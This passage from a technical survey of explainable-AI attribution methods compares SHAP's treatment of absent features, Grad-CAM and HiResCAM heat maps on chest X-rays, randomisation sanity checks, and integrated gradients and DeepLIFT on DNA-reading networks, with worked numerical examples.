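| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Scores of x1 and x2 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Independent replacement, which researchers call interventional or marginal, draws the absent features from the data without regard to the known ones. Conditional replacement takes the known features into account. If x2 is 2, then x1 must be 2 as well, so knowing x2 is as good as knowing x1. Sarpong and Commey note that the two choices agree only if the features are independent.

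Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a version of this example with two binary features to argue for independent replacement, on the grounds that x2 should get a score of zero because the model ignores it. They treat the model as a device whose inputs cause its output, however the measured quantities are related in the world. Independent replacement simulates setting one input of that device and leaving the others alone to learn what that input does. Conditional scores also break the dummy axiom in the sense users care about. The Shapley formula gives zero to features that add nothing to any coalition, but under conditioning x2 adds something even though the model never uses it.

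Lundberg and Lee define a feature's absence conditionally, but KernelSHAP approximates this by replacing absent features independently of the present ones. Based on the argument above, Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation right and the definition wrong. They wrote their paper partly to stop others from changing the software to fit the definition, and they report that the tree software has since changed to match their view.

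The main argument for conditioning is that independent replacement makes the scores depend on predictions for inputs unlike any real data, which is also the complaint about LIME's altered copies. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the first two, a relation that independent replacement will almost always break. A dishonest developer can exploit this dependence on unrealistic inputs. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate against a protected group on real records but not on the artificial ones KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations looked fair.

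Conditioning can also reveal the indirect influence of a feature the model doesn't use. If a lender's model uses postcodes, and postcodes correlate with race, an auditor may want race to receive a score, but independent replacement will always give it zero because race isn't an input.

However, conditional scores depend on which features someone lists. Suppose a copy of x2 joins the test function's inputs, and knowing either copy gives the same information as knowing both. Then x1 adds 2 in the two orders out of six where it comes first and 1 in the other four, so its score falls from 1.5 to 1.33, even though the model behaves the same. Each copy of x2 gets −0.17, a total of −0.33 instead of −0.5. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could differ for this reason. Conditioning also requires estimating how every coalition of features predicts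 the rest, which means 2^d distributions for d features.

TreeSHAP's branch weights only approximate conditioning. In the tree above, the first split is on age, so when only blood pressure is known TreeSHAP gives the two age groups equal weight. But people with high blood pressure are usually older. If 80 per cent of them are over 60, the 70-year-old's scores come out as follows:

| Treatment of absent features | Age | Blood pressure |
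|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP's branch weights | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| Independent replacement | 2.69 | 2.81 |
| Exact conditioning | 2.05 | 3.45 |

All three pairs are exact Shapley values and add up to 5.5, but age ranks first in one pair and second in the other two. "Exact" means that the values are computed without approximation once we define what it means for a feature to be absent. The tree software also offers independent replacement, which uses background records and takes longer when there are more records.

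Both approaches have critics who want explanations to reflect real-world causes. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a case where x1 partly determines x2, and the model uses both. Independent replacement misses the effect that x1 has through x2. Conditioning lets a known x2 change the estimate of x1, so it credits x2 with influence that belongs to x1. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) handles absent features by setting the known features and letting those they affect change in response. Sun and colleagues go further by scoring each causal link separately. These methods need a causal diagram, which would be hard to draw and even harder to defend for 79 medical measurements.

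Independent replacement is the better default for finding faults in a model, because an input the model ignores reliably gets a score of zero. Conditioning is more useful for checking whether predictions carry information about a protected trait, which independent replacement doesn't measure.

### From one person to the whole model

The usual global summary is each feature's average absolute score. Using absolute values keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling. *A multi-stage stacking framework for accurate and interpretable life expectancy modeling*, an August 2026 study, ranks its features by this average, then adds up the averages within groups such as health spending and environmental exposures.

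A feature's average effect combines the size of its effects with the number of people affected. A feature that adds 0.01 to everyone's score has the same average as one that adds 1 to one person in a hundred. Lundberg and colleagues therefore drew each person's score as a dot, with one row per feature and colours showing whether the feature's value was high or low. In the mortality model, many laboratory results had modest averages but sharply raised the predicted risk for a small share of people. The rare, large effects always increased predicted risk. An abnormal test result can predict an early death in many ways, but there are apparently few ways it can predict an unusually long life.

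Neither kind of summary takes account of whether the predictions are right. SAGE does, by redefining a coalition's worth as the amount by which the model's average error falls when it is given those features, compared with having none. Suppose a model predicts x1 + x2, but the true outcome is x1 alone, and the two features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Their average absolute SHAP scores are equal, since the model uses both in the same way. The average squared error, however, is 1 with no features, 0 with x1 alone, 2 with x2 alone and 1 with both. Adding x1 lowers the error by 1 whether it is added first or second, and adding x2 raises it by 1. The SAGE scores are therefore 1 for x1 and −1 for x2, which shows a developer that x2 makes the predictions worse, whereas the SHAP averages alone would give no reason to drop it.

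Unlike the average absolute score, SAGE needs the true outcomes. The idea of sharing out a global quantity is older than SHAP. Kruskal, and later Lipovetsky and Conklin, used it to divide the variation that a linear regression explains.

Lundberg and colleagues also divided the error on individual predictions among the features to monitor a model in use. Their test model predicted how long hospital procedures would take, and they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data. The swap was barely visible in the overall error, but the part attributed to the room 6 feature clearly showed when it happened.

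### Objections to Shapley explanations

Kumar and colleagues doubt that the axioms suit explanations at all. Additivity is the weakest of the four axioms. Game theorists have called it mathematically convenient, and there is no obvious reason to care how the explanations of two models add up. Additivity works well for linear models, where a feature's score is its coefficient times its distance from the mean. But when a model multiplies independent features with mean 0, every feature gets the same score. If f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2, the prediction at (10, 0.1) is 1, and both inputs score 0.5, although one is a hundred times larger.

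An equal split makes sense because the average prediction is 0 if either factor is unknown, so neither input has an effect without the other. The scores correctly reflect this dependence by giving both inputs equal credit, but they don't show that the effect is joint. Interaction values would show it, though they add one number for every pair of features.

Kumar and colleagues also show that a SHAP score is a poor guide to what a person should change. In the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1, the average prediction is 0. A person with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2, so x has a score of 2. That person may conclude that raising x further would help, but 2 is the maximum, and any change to x lowers the prediction. Defenders can answer that SHAP is meant to explain a difference from the average, not to give advice. This is still a problem for a lender that must state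 its reasons for a rejection, because applicants will naturally read those reasons as advice.

Users misread the scores in other ways. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for use. In another study, Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. These findings reflect the users as much as the scores, so better training might change them.

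Sundararajan and Najmi noticed that, for the model x1 + x2, two inputs with the same value can get different scores, which seems to violate symmetry. Janzing and colleagues give a fairly complete answer, which is that the inputs may have different averages. Someone 1.9 metres tall is more unusual in one country than in another, and a score that measures the distance from the average should reflect that.

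The most radical critics start from a logical definition of relevance. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. Changing features outside such a set cannot change the prediction, and removing any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. Their example has three binary inputs. The output equals x2 if x1 is 1, and x3 if x1 is 0.

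At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and x3 is irrelevant because fixing x1 at 1 and x2 at 0 guarantees that output. But if all eight inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values of x1, x2 and x3 are −1/4, −3/8 and 1/8. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1, and x1 is relevant because x1 and x2 together guarantee the output, but its Shapley value is 0. Knowing x1 raises the average prediction by 1/4 if only x2 is already known and lowers it by 1/4 if only x3 is, so the two effects cancel.

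The arithmetic is correct, but whether the result is a failure depends on what question the scores are meant to answer. When x1 is unknown, learning that x3 is 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 3/4, and x3's score of 1/8 is an accurate share of that kind of influence. The score misleads only someone who takes it to mean that x3 helped guarantee the result. The zero for x1 is harder to defend, because x1 decides which of the other two inputs counts, and a user who saw only the scores would ignore x1.

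The critics anticipated the objection that examples with only three inputs prove little. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of binary inputs, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds initial experiments on publicly available classifiers. Neither paper shows how often the problem misleads people who use large models.

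Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the SHAP software with exact Shapley values on decision trees with six to ten inputs. The software ranked all the features correctly for only 113 of 3,200 predictions (3.5 per cent). Random sampling is unlikely to explain these errors, because ten features have only 1,024 coalitions. Some of the misordered pairs may be near-ties, which a small error can reverse, but about 30 per cent of the predictions had more than eight pairs in the wrong order.

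Critics have since changed their explanation of what is wrong with SHAP. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole concept fundamentally flawed and suggested that some coalitions of features should not count. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps Shapley's formula and attributes the problem to how a coalition's worth is defined. It proposes a logic-based definition, but still advises against existing SHAP software where rigour is paramount. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) repeats that the present scores can mislead people who make high-stakes decisions.

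A simple definition of this kind gives a coalition a worth of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. The scores then become 1/2, 1/2 and 0 at (1, 0, 1), and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 at (1, 1, 1), so both anomalies disappear. However, deciding whether a feature is relevant is computationally very hard for many kinds of model, although it is feasible for decision trees. The definition also suits yes-or-no decisions better than graded predictions. The mortality model adds up many trees to produce a risk, and few small sets of measurements could guarantee its exact value. Someone applying the definition would first have to choose a threshold, such as a doubled risk, and then explain why a person falls above it.

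## Grad-CAM and a network that reads chest X-rays

Unlike the 79 measurements in the mortality model, the individual pixels of a chest X-ray mean nothing to a doctor on their own. Explanations of networks that read X-rays are therefore usually heat maps of the regions that count towards a diagnosis. Many companies that sell such networks include these maps in their products. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested whether the maps mark the places where radiologists see disease.

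The convolutional networks learned from CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The training labels give the findings in each X-ray but not their locations. The test set had 668 X-rays from 500 other patients and covered ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and implanted devices.

The study compared seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT but not SHAP or LIME. The other four were occlusion, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM (both relatives of Grad-CAM), and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes scores back through the layers much as DeepLIFT does. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP produce speckled maps, so Saporta and colleagues blurred their maps before comparing them with the radiologists' outlines.

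Two radiologists outlined every finding, and their outlines served as the reference. Three others outlined the same findings independently, which showed how well people do at the task. The study used two measures:

- Overlap (intersection over union) is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either. A brightness threshold turns each heat map into an outline.
- The hit rate is how often the single most representative point lies inside the reference outline. For a heat map this is the brightest pixel, and the radiologists marked a point themselves.

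Grad-CAM on a network called DenseNet121 generally located the findings best, so Saporta and colleagues compared that combination with the three radiologists.

| Grad-CAM compared with radiologists | Overlap | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the ten findings | 26.6% worse | 29.4% worse |
| Findings where it was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings where it was significantly better | 2 | 0 |
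| Lung lesions (the largest gap) | 76.2% worse | 65.9% worse |

These figures come from the preprint; the version published in 2022 gives the average gap in overlap as 24.0 per cent. The comparison gave Grad-CAM an advantage because it left out X-rays where the network had missed the finding. Radiologists also disagree about where a disease ends. Their average overlap with the reference was highest for an enlarged heart, at only 0.72.

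The network detected implanted devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, almost perfectly, but its Grad-CAM maps usually failed to locate them. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, the network would give the one with the device the higher score about 97 per cent of the time. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on a device in only 36 per cent of cases, compared with over 90 per cent for the radiologists' points.

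Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregular. When a disease appeared in several places, the map often merged them into one large area. The maps matched the reference somewhat better when the network was more confident, but the correlation over all findings was weak (0.29).

Later studies of medical images report better results, but they used easier tests or different images. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from a newer chest X-ray network and found that 95 per cent matched the expected region completely or partly. A partial match is much easier to achieve than overlap with an outline, and the review included only X-rays that the network had classified correctly. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average overlap of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91 on 912 CT images. The few lesions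 that its maps missed were typically faint or under 3 millimetres across, which fits the earlier finding about size. Three radiologists in that study were more accurate with the maps (99.9 per cent) than without them (96.7 per cent), but they had already read the same scans without the maps, so some of the gain may come from the second reading. The reference outlines from the 2021 study are still used, for example in *MedicalPatchNet*, which compares Grad-CAM with a network designed to produce its own maps.

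### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks with a particular ending. In these networks, the last convolutional layer produces K feature maps. The next step, global average pooling, reduces each map to its average, and a single fully connected layer computes the score of each class as a weighted sum of the averages. If A(k, i, j) is the value of map k in cell (i, j), Z is the number of cells and w(k, c) is the weight of map k for class c, the score is

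S(c) = Σk w(k, c) · (1/Z) Σij A(k, i, j)

Changing the order of the sums gives the same score as an average over cells:

S(c) = (1/Z) Σij [ Σk w(k, c) · A(k, i, j) ]

The expression in square brackets has one value per cell, and these values form the CAM heat map:

CAM(i, j) = Σk w(k, c) · A(k, i, j)

The map is therefore an exact breakdown of the class score by location, apart from any constant that the last layer adds.

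Many networks end differently. VGG-16, a standard image network, has several fully connected layers at the end, so no single weight connects a feature map to a class. To use CAM, developers had to replace those layers and retrain the network, which raised its classification error on ImageNet from 30.4 to 33.4 per cent. Selvaraju and colleagues avoided this by using gradients in place of the missing weights. Grad-CAM has five steps:

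1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Calculate the gradient of the class score y(c) with respect to every cell of every map. The score is the raw one, before the network converts it into a probability.
3. Average the gradients over each map to get one weight per map.
4. Add up the maps, multiplied by their weights, and set negative values to zero.
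5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by interpolation.

Steps 3 and 4 in symbols are

α(k, c) = (1/Z) Σij ∂y(c)/∂A(k, i, j)

Grad-CAM(i, j) = max(0, Σk α(k, c) · A(k, i, j))

On a network that CAM can handle, the gradient is w(k, c)/Z in every cell of map k, so Grad-CAM gives the positive part of CAM's map, except for a constant factor that disappears when the software rescales the colours. Because Grad-CAM needs only gradients, it also works on networks that do more than classify images, if they have a convolutional layer.

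Step 4 removes negative values because they probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class. Reversing the sign of the gradients gives a map of the regions that count against the class.

The map can be no finer than the feature maps it comes from. VGG-16 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and halves their width and height four times before the last convolutional layer, leaving 14 by 14 cells that each cover 16 by 16 pixels. An earlier layer would give a finer map, but its features are less specific to a class. Saporta and colleagues suspect that this coarseness is part of the reason Grad-CAM performed poorly on X-rays. They enlarged maps of 14 by 14 cells to about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so each cell covered a square roughly 143 pixels wide, much wider than a catheter.

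### What the averaging loses

Step 3 reduces all the gradients of a map to one number. If one fully connected layer takes the four cells of a single 2 by 2 map as its input and gives them weights of 1, 0, 0 and −1, the gradients equal those weights.

| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Activation × gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
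| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The class score is 4 − 2 = 2, and the top left cell supplies all the positive evidence. But the gradients average to zero, so the map gets a weight of zero and Grad-CAM shows nothing.

Averaging can also make Grad-CAM highlight a cell that has no effect on the score. If the gradients are 1, 0, 0 and 0, their average is 0.25. Grad-CAM then gives the top left cell a value of 1 and the bottom right cell 0.5, although the bottom right cell's weight is zero.

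Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed leaving out the average. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the maps:

HiResCAM(i, j) = Σk ∂y(c)/∂A(k, i, j) · A(k, i, j)

In the table, this gives 4 and −2, the two terms that make up the score. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM always reproduces the terms of the class score if the network ends in one fully connected layer and the method uses the last convolutional layer. Whether the choice between the two methods matters depends on how the network ends:

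| End of the network | Examples | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then one fully connected layer | ResNet, DenseNet, GoogLeNet | Exact, same map as CAM | Exact, same map as CAM |
| One fully connected layer that reads every cell | Modified ResNet and DenseNet in the HiResCAM experiments | Can mark unused cells | Exact |
| Several fully connected layers | VGG-16 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

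The best network in the X-ray study was a DenseNet, which belongs in the first row. The gradients within each of its final feature maps are all equal, so averaging them loses nothing, and HiResCAM would have produced the same heatmaps as Grad-CAM. Averaging therefore can't explain the poor match with the radiologists.

Even an exact map is exact only for the cells of the last feature maps. In a deep network, each cell responds to a region of the image much larger than the square it covers in the enlarged map, so a bright cell can reflect evidence from somewhat outside that square.

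Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on everyday photographs, using networks from the second row of the table. They report that HiResCAM's maps were at zero distance from the locations the networks used, but this follows from the proof and is not a separate test. Their study of 42 crowd workers is more informative. The workers compared 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method made which. For 16 of the 20 kinds of object, they more often said Grad-CAM highlighted the larger area, and for 18 they more often said it focused better on the object. Grad-CAM, though less faithful, also located the objects slightly better, overlapping their true outlines by 31.8 per cent against HiResCAM's 29.1 on one network and 29.4 against 28.9 on the other.

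The same tendency can mislead on medical images. In examples from a network that reads chest CT scans, Grad-CAM's maps for lung abnormalities highlighted the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM's highlighted the lungs.

### Finding the object and explaining the model

A heat map can correctly localise an object or disease and still be unfaithful to the model. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful map highlights the tracks and scores badly on overlap with the train. Draelos and Carin therefore argue that nobody should use overlap to judge whether an explanation is correct.

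The X-ray results are open to the same doubt. Saporta and colleagues point out that poor localisation could mean that the network relies on the wrong places and the map shows this correctly, that the network relies on the right places and the map is wrong, or that both are at fault. The results don't show which explanation is correct. When the map misses a pacemaker, the network may have detected it from something else in the image, or Grad-CAM may have blurred out the small object. In the first case the map is a useful warning, but in the second it could lead a hospital to reject a good network. Saporta and colleagues conclude that doctors should not rely on such maps to check which parts of an image a network uses.

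Most of the original evidence for Grad-CAM is about localisation. On ImageNet, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright region of each map and counted an error if the box or the class was wrong. The error rate was 56.5 per cent for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, 57.2 per cent for CAM on its retrained network and 61.1 per cent for a method based on plain pixel gradients. In another test, the brightest point had to fall on the named object, and the map had to stay dim for objects that weren't there. Grad-CAM succeeded in 70.6 per cent of cases and a competing method in 60.3 per cent.

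To test faithfulness, they compared the maps with occlusion on 2,510 images. They describe the two as very similar in one example, but the average rank correlation was only 0.25. The best of the other methods they tried reached 0.22, but even 0.25 leaves much of the ranking unexplained.

A more convincing example is a network that Selvaraju and colleagues trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 photographs of each from an image search. It was 82 per cent accurate on a test set, but the Grad-CAM maps revealed a problem by highlighting faces and hairstyles, which should not have mattered. In the training photographs, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, while keeping the number of photographs the same, accuracy rose to 90 per cent.

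They also ran two studies with crowd workers, but these tested a variant, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged map by the output of a pixel-level method called guided backpropagation to produce an image as sharp as the original photograph. In the first study, 43 workers saw explanations for photographs containing two kinds of object and had to say which kind each explanation depicted. They were right 61 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44 per cent with guided backpropagation alone. In the second, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, for images that both had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, with positive numbers meaning that VGG-16 seemed more reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone.

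### Networks with random weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing whether a heat map changes when what the network has learned is removed. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output towards the input. In another, they trained a network on images with randomly assigned labels. A map that looks much the same afterwards cannot show much about what the original network learned.

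According to Draelos and Carin, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because they still produced convincing maps. This weakens the two studies with crowd workers, which tested Guided Grad-CAM, because much of that method's sharp detail comes from guided backpropagation. Other researchers have found that guided backpropagation produces this detail by partly reconstructing the input image.

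*Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026) repeats the first test with methods from all five families. It measures how similar each method's maps for 565 ImageNet photographs are before and after the weights in all convolutional and fully connected layers are randomized. One measure compares how the maps rank the pixels, and the other compares the directions of their edges. Similarity near zero means that the map depends on what the network has learned.

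| Method | VGG-16, ranking | VGG-16, edges | ResNet-50, ranking | ResNet-50, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.86 | – | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.08 | 0.87 | – | – |

The dashes mark maps that became completely uniform because the randomised network no longer responded when patches were removed. LIME and KernelSHAP have very high edge values on VGG-16 because both used superpixels, whose borders come from the photograph and don't depend on the network.

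Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT multiply each pixel's weight by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the map keeps some of the photograph's outline. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a bright pixel can contribute more than a dark one with the same weight. But it makes a crisp outline of a dog poor evidence that the network has learned to recognise dogs.

The test can err in both directions. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that similarity can stay deceptively high, because some of the input's structure survives when the layers nearest the output are randomized. An uninformative method can also pass easily, since a procedure that drew a new random map each time would get a perfect result.

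### Five methods on the same photographs

*Playing the Network Backward* also tests localisation and faithfulness separately. For localisation, one measure is the share of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels that lie on the object. For faithfulness, there are two deletion tests, both of which replace the removed parts with an average colour. One removes individual pixels, about 1 per cent of the image at a time, and averages the class score over the first fifth of the removals. The other removes squares of 39 by 39 pixels and averages over the whole process. The results for ResNet-50 are:

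| Method | Top pixels on the object (higher is better) | Pixel deletion (lower is better) | Patch deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.85 | 6.15 | 4.34 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.82 | 5.81 | 4.73 |
| LIME | 0.72 | 5.99 | 4.76 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 5.29 | 4.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 5.83 | 4.95 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM is the best of the five methods at locating the object and the worst at pixel deletion. The averaging of gradients cannot explain the poor deletion result, because ResNet-50 is one of the networks where Grad-CAM exactly reflects the last step of the calculation. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM again leads on localisation, though only slightly ahead of KernelSHAP, and DeepLIFT again leads on pixel deletion.

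When the test removes patches instead of pixels, Grad-CAM comes first of the five on both networks, probably because its smooth maps can rank regions but not the pixels within them. DeepLIFT scores each pixel separately, so its top pixels can be scattered across the fine details the network depends on. The two deletion tests also remove different amounts of the image, which may explain some of the reversal. LRP, with settings chosen on a small set of validation images, did better than all five on both tests and both networks.

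The paper also reports how often the brightest part of the map touches the object. LIME and KernelSHAP score highest, with 93 and 97 per cent on ResNet-50, compared with 87 per cent for Grad-CAM. But the measure inflates their scores, because every pixel in a superpixel has the same score and one pixel on the object is enough for a hit. On a vision transformer, KernelSHAP no longer scored highest when the test used one randomly chosen pixel from the brightest superpixel.

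Grad-CAM was also the most stable of the five when the researchers added random noise to the photographs. On ResNet-50, the largest change in its map averaged 29 per cent of the map's original size, compared with about 92 per cent for LIME and KernelSHAP and over 120 per cent for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The coarseness of its map probably helps, since noise in individual pixels largely averages out within a cell.

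Grad-CAM is therefore a good choice among the five methods for a user who wants to know which part of a photograph matters, particularly on a network that ends in global average pooling. It cannot show which details within that part matter, and a finding such as a catheter or a small lung lesion may consist entirely of those details.

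## Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on networks that read DNA

Proteins that switch genes on and off bind to short patterns in DNA called motifs, some only six letters long. To explain why a network predicts that a protein will bind to a sequence, an attribution method has to score single letters, and Grad-CAM's maps are too coarse for that. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT score every input number separately.

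In real DNA, nobody knows all the letters that matter, so Shrikumar and colleagues tested both methods on artificial sequences of 200 letters. They drew A, C, G and T at random with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, then inserted motifs that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 recognise. A quarter of the sequences received both kinds of motif, a quarter only GATA1 motifs, a quarter only TAL1 motifs and a quarter none. Each kind of motif could appear up to three times in a sequence, at random positions.

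A small convolutional network learned three yes-or-no tasks on these sequences: whether both motifs were present, whether GATA1 was present and whether TAL1 was present. Good scores for TAL1 motifs would be high in the TAL1 task and near zero in the GATA1 task, and both kinds of motif would score high in the task that requires both. Closer matches to a motif would also score higher.

### Plateaus and thresholds

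The simplest method in the experiment was gradient times input, which multiplies each input number by the gradient of the output with respect to it. In a linear model without a constant term, each product is exactly that input's contribution to the output. The method fails at the plateaus and thresholds in neural networks.

The function y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises with x until x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises y from 0 to 1. This problem, called saturation, also makes occlusion fail.

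Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the threshold problem with a ReLU that outputs zero until its input exceeds 10. When the input is just below 10, gradient times input gives a score of 0. When the input is just above 10, the score jumps to slightly more than 10, although the output is still close to zero. The method assigns the offsetting −10 to the network's constant term, which is not part of the input.

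### Integrated gradients: adding up the slope along a line

Integrated gradients looks at the gradient everywhere between the baseline and the input, so it also sees the slope before the plateau. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of feature i as

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The integral is the average gradient along that line. On the line from 0 to 2, the plateau function has a gradient of 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by x − x′ = 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the total rise in y.

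On the two-input function, the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) passes through the points (3α, α). The function is zero until α reaches 0.5, because 3α − 1 − α is negative before then. After that, the gradient is 1 for x1 and −1 for x2. The average gradients are therefore 0.5 and −0.5, and the scores are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

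IG(i) ≈ (x(i) − x′(i)) · (1/m) · Σ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂x(i), for k = 1 to m

Too few points give the wrong total, and completeness reveals the error. The scores for the two-input function should add up to 1:

| Number of points | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.80 | −0.60 | 1.20 |
| 25 | 1.56 | −0.52 | 1.04 |
| 101 | 1.51 | −0.50 | 1.01 |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the true difference, and they recommend adding points if the error is larger. They used 100 to 1,000 points for a translation system built on LSTMs because that network is highly non-linear.

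### The axioms behind the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method to satisfy a list of axioms, because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. Completeness is on the list, and so is the dummy axiom from game theory. The others are:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different predictions, that feature gets a score other than zero. Plain gradients violate this on the plateau.
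- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

Any path on which each feature moves from its baseline value to its actual value without reversing gives a method that satisfies all of these. On the two-input function, raising one input fully before the other gives the scores for one order of arrival in the Shapley calculation. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

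Averages over several paths also satisfy the axioms, and SHAP with a single baseline is such an average. The axioms therefore aren't enough to choose between SHAP and integrated gradients, which agree on the test function but not in general. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is the smaller input along the whole line from the baseline, while Shapley values give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

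### DeepLIFT: one large step instead of many small ones

DeepLIFT runs the network once on the input and once on the baseline (its inventors call it the "reference") and records how much each neuron's value differs between the two. A single backward pass then distributes the difference in the output among the inputs. At each neuron, the method calculates a multiplier, which is the contribution of a change divided by the size of the change. A multiplier resembles a gradient, but for a large step instead of an infinitely small one.

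For a layer that computes weighted sums, the multipliers are the weights. For a function of one input, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule divides the change in the neuron's output by the change in its input:

multiplier = Δy / Δx

If Δx is close to zero, the software uses the ordinary gradient to avoid dividing by a tiny number. DeepLIFT multiplies the multipliers along each path from an input to the final output, then adds up the results for all the paths. The input's score is this sum times the input's difference from the baseline.

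On the plateau function, 1 − x falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is 0.5. The two minus signs in the function cancel, so x gets a credit of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The threshold causes no problem either, because a ReLU that has barely switched on has a small Δy and passes back little credit.

The Rescale rule can still give a score of 0 to an input that matters when positive and negative effects meet at a ReLU. For example, a network can compute min(x1, x2) as x1 − max(0, x1 − x2). At (3, 1), x1 contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, so its score is 0 and the rule attributes the whole output to x2. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading, since the output depends on both inputs.

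Their second rule, RevealCancel, treats the positive part Δx⁺ and the negative part Δx⁻ of the change separately. If the neuron computes y = g(x) and x⁰ is its input at the baseline, then

Δy⁺ = ½ [g(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − g(x⁰)] + ½ [g(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − g(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ follows from the same formula with the two parts exchanged. Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ are the Shapley values of two players, the positive part and the negative part. In the example, the positive part is 3 and the negative part is −1, so the formula gives Δy⁺ = 2.5 and Δy⁻ = −0.5, and both inputs get a contribution score of 0.5.

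RevealCancel can also create noise. Suppose a ReLU's input rises from −2 at the baseline to −1, through positive changes totalling 3 and negative changes totalling −2. The ReLU outputs 0 in both cases, so Rescale assigns no contribution to either set of changes. RevealCancel assigns 0.5 to the positive changes and −0.5 to the negative ones, because the positive changes alone would have activated the neuron.

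### One function, two networks, two sets of scores

The test function has a twin:

max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

The two networks differ internally only when x1 is below 1, and there both outputs are zero, so they compute the same function. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule nevertheless gives them different scores at (3, 1):

| | Function as written | Rewritten network |
|---|---|---|
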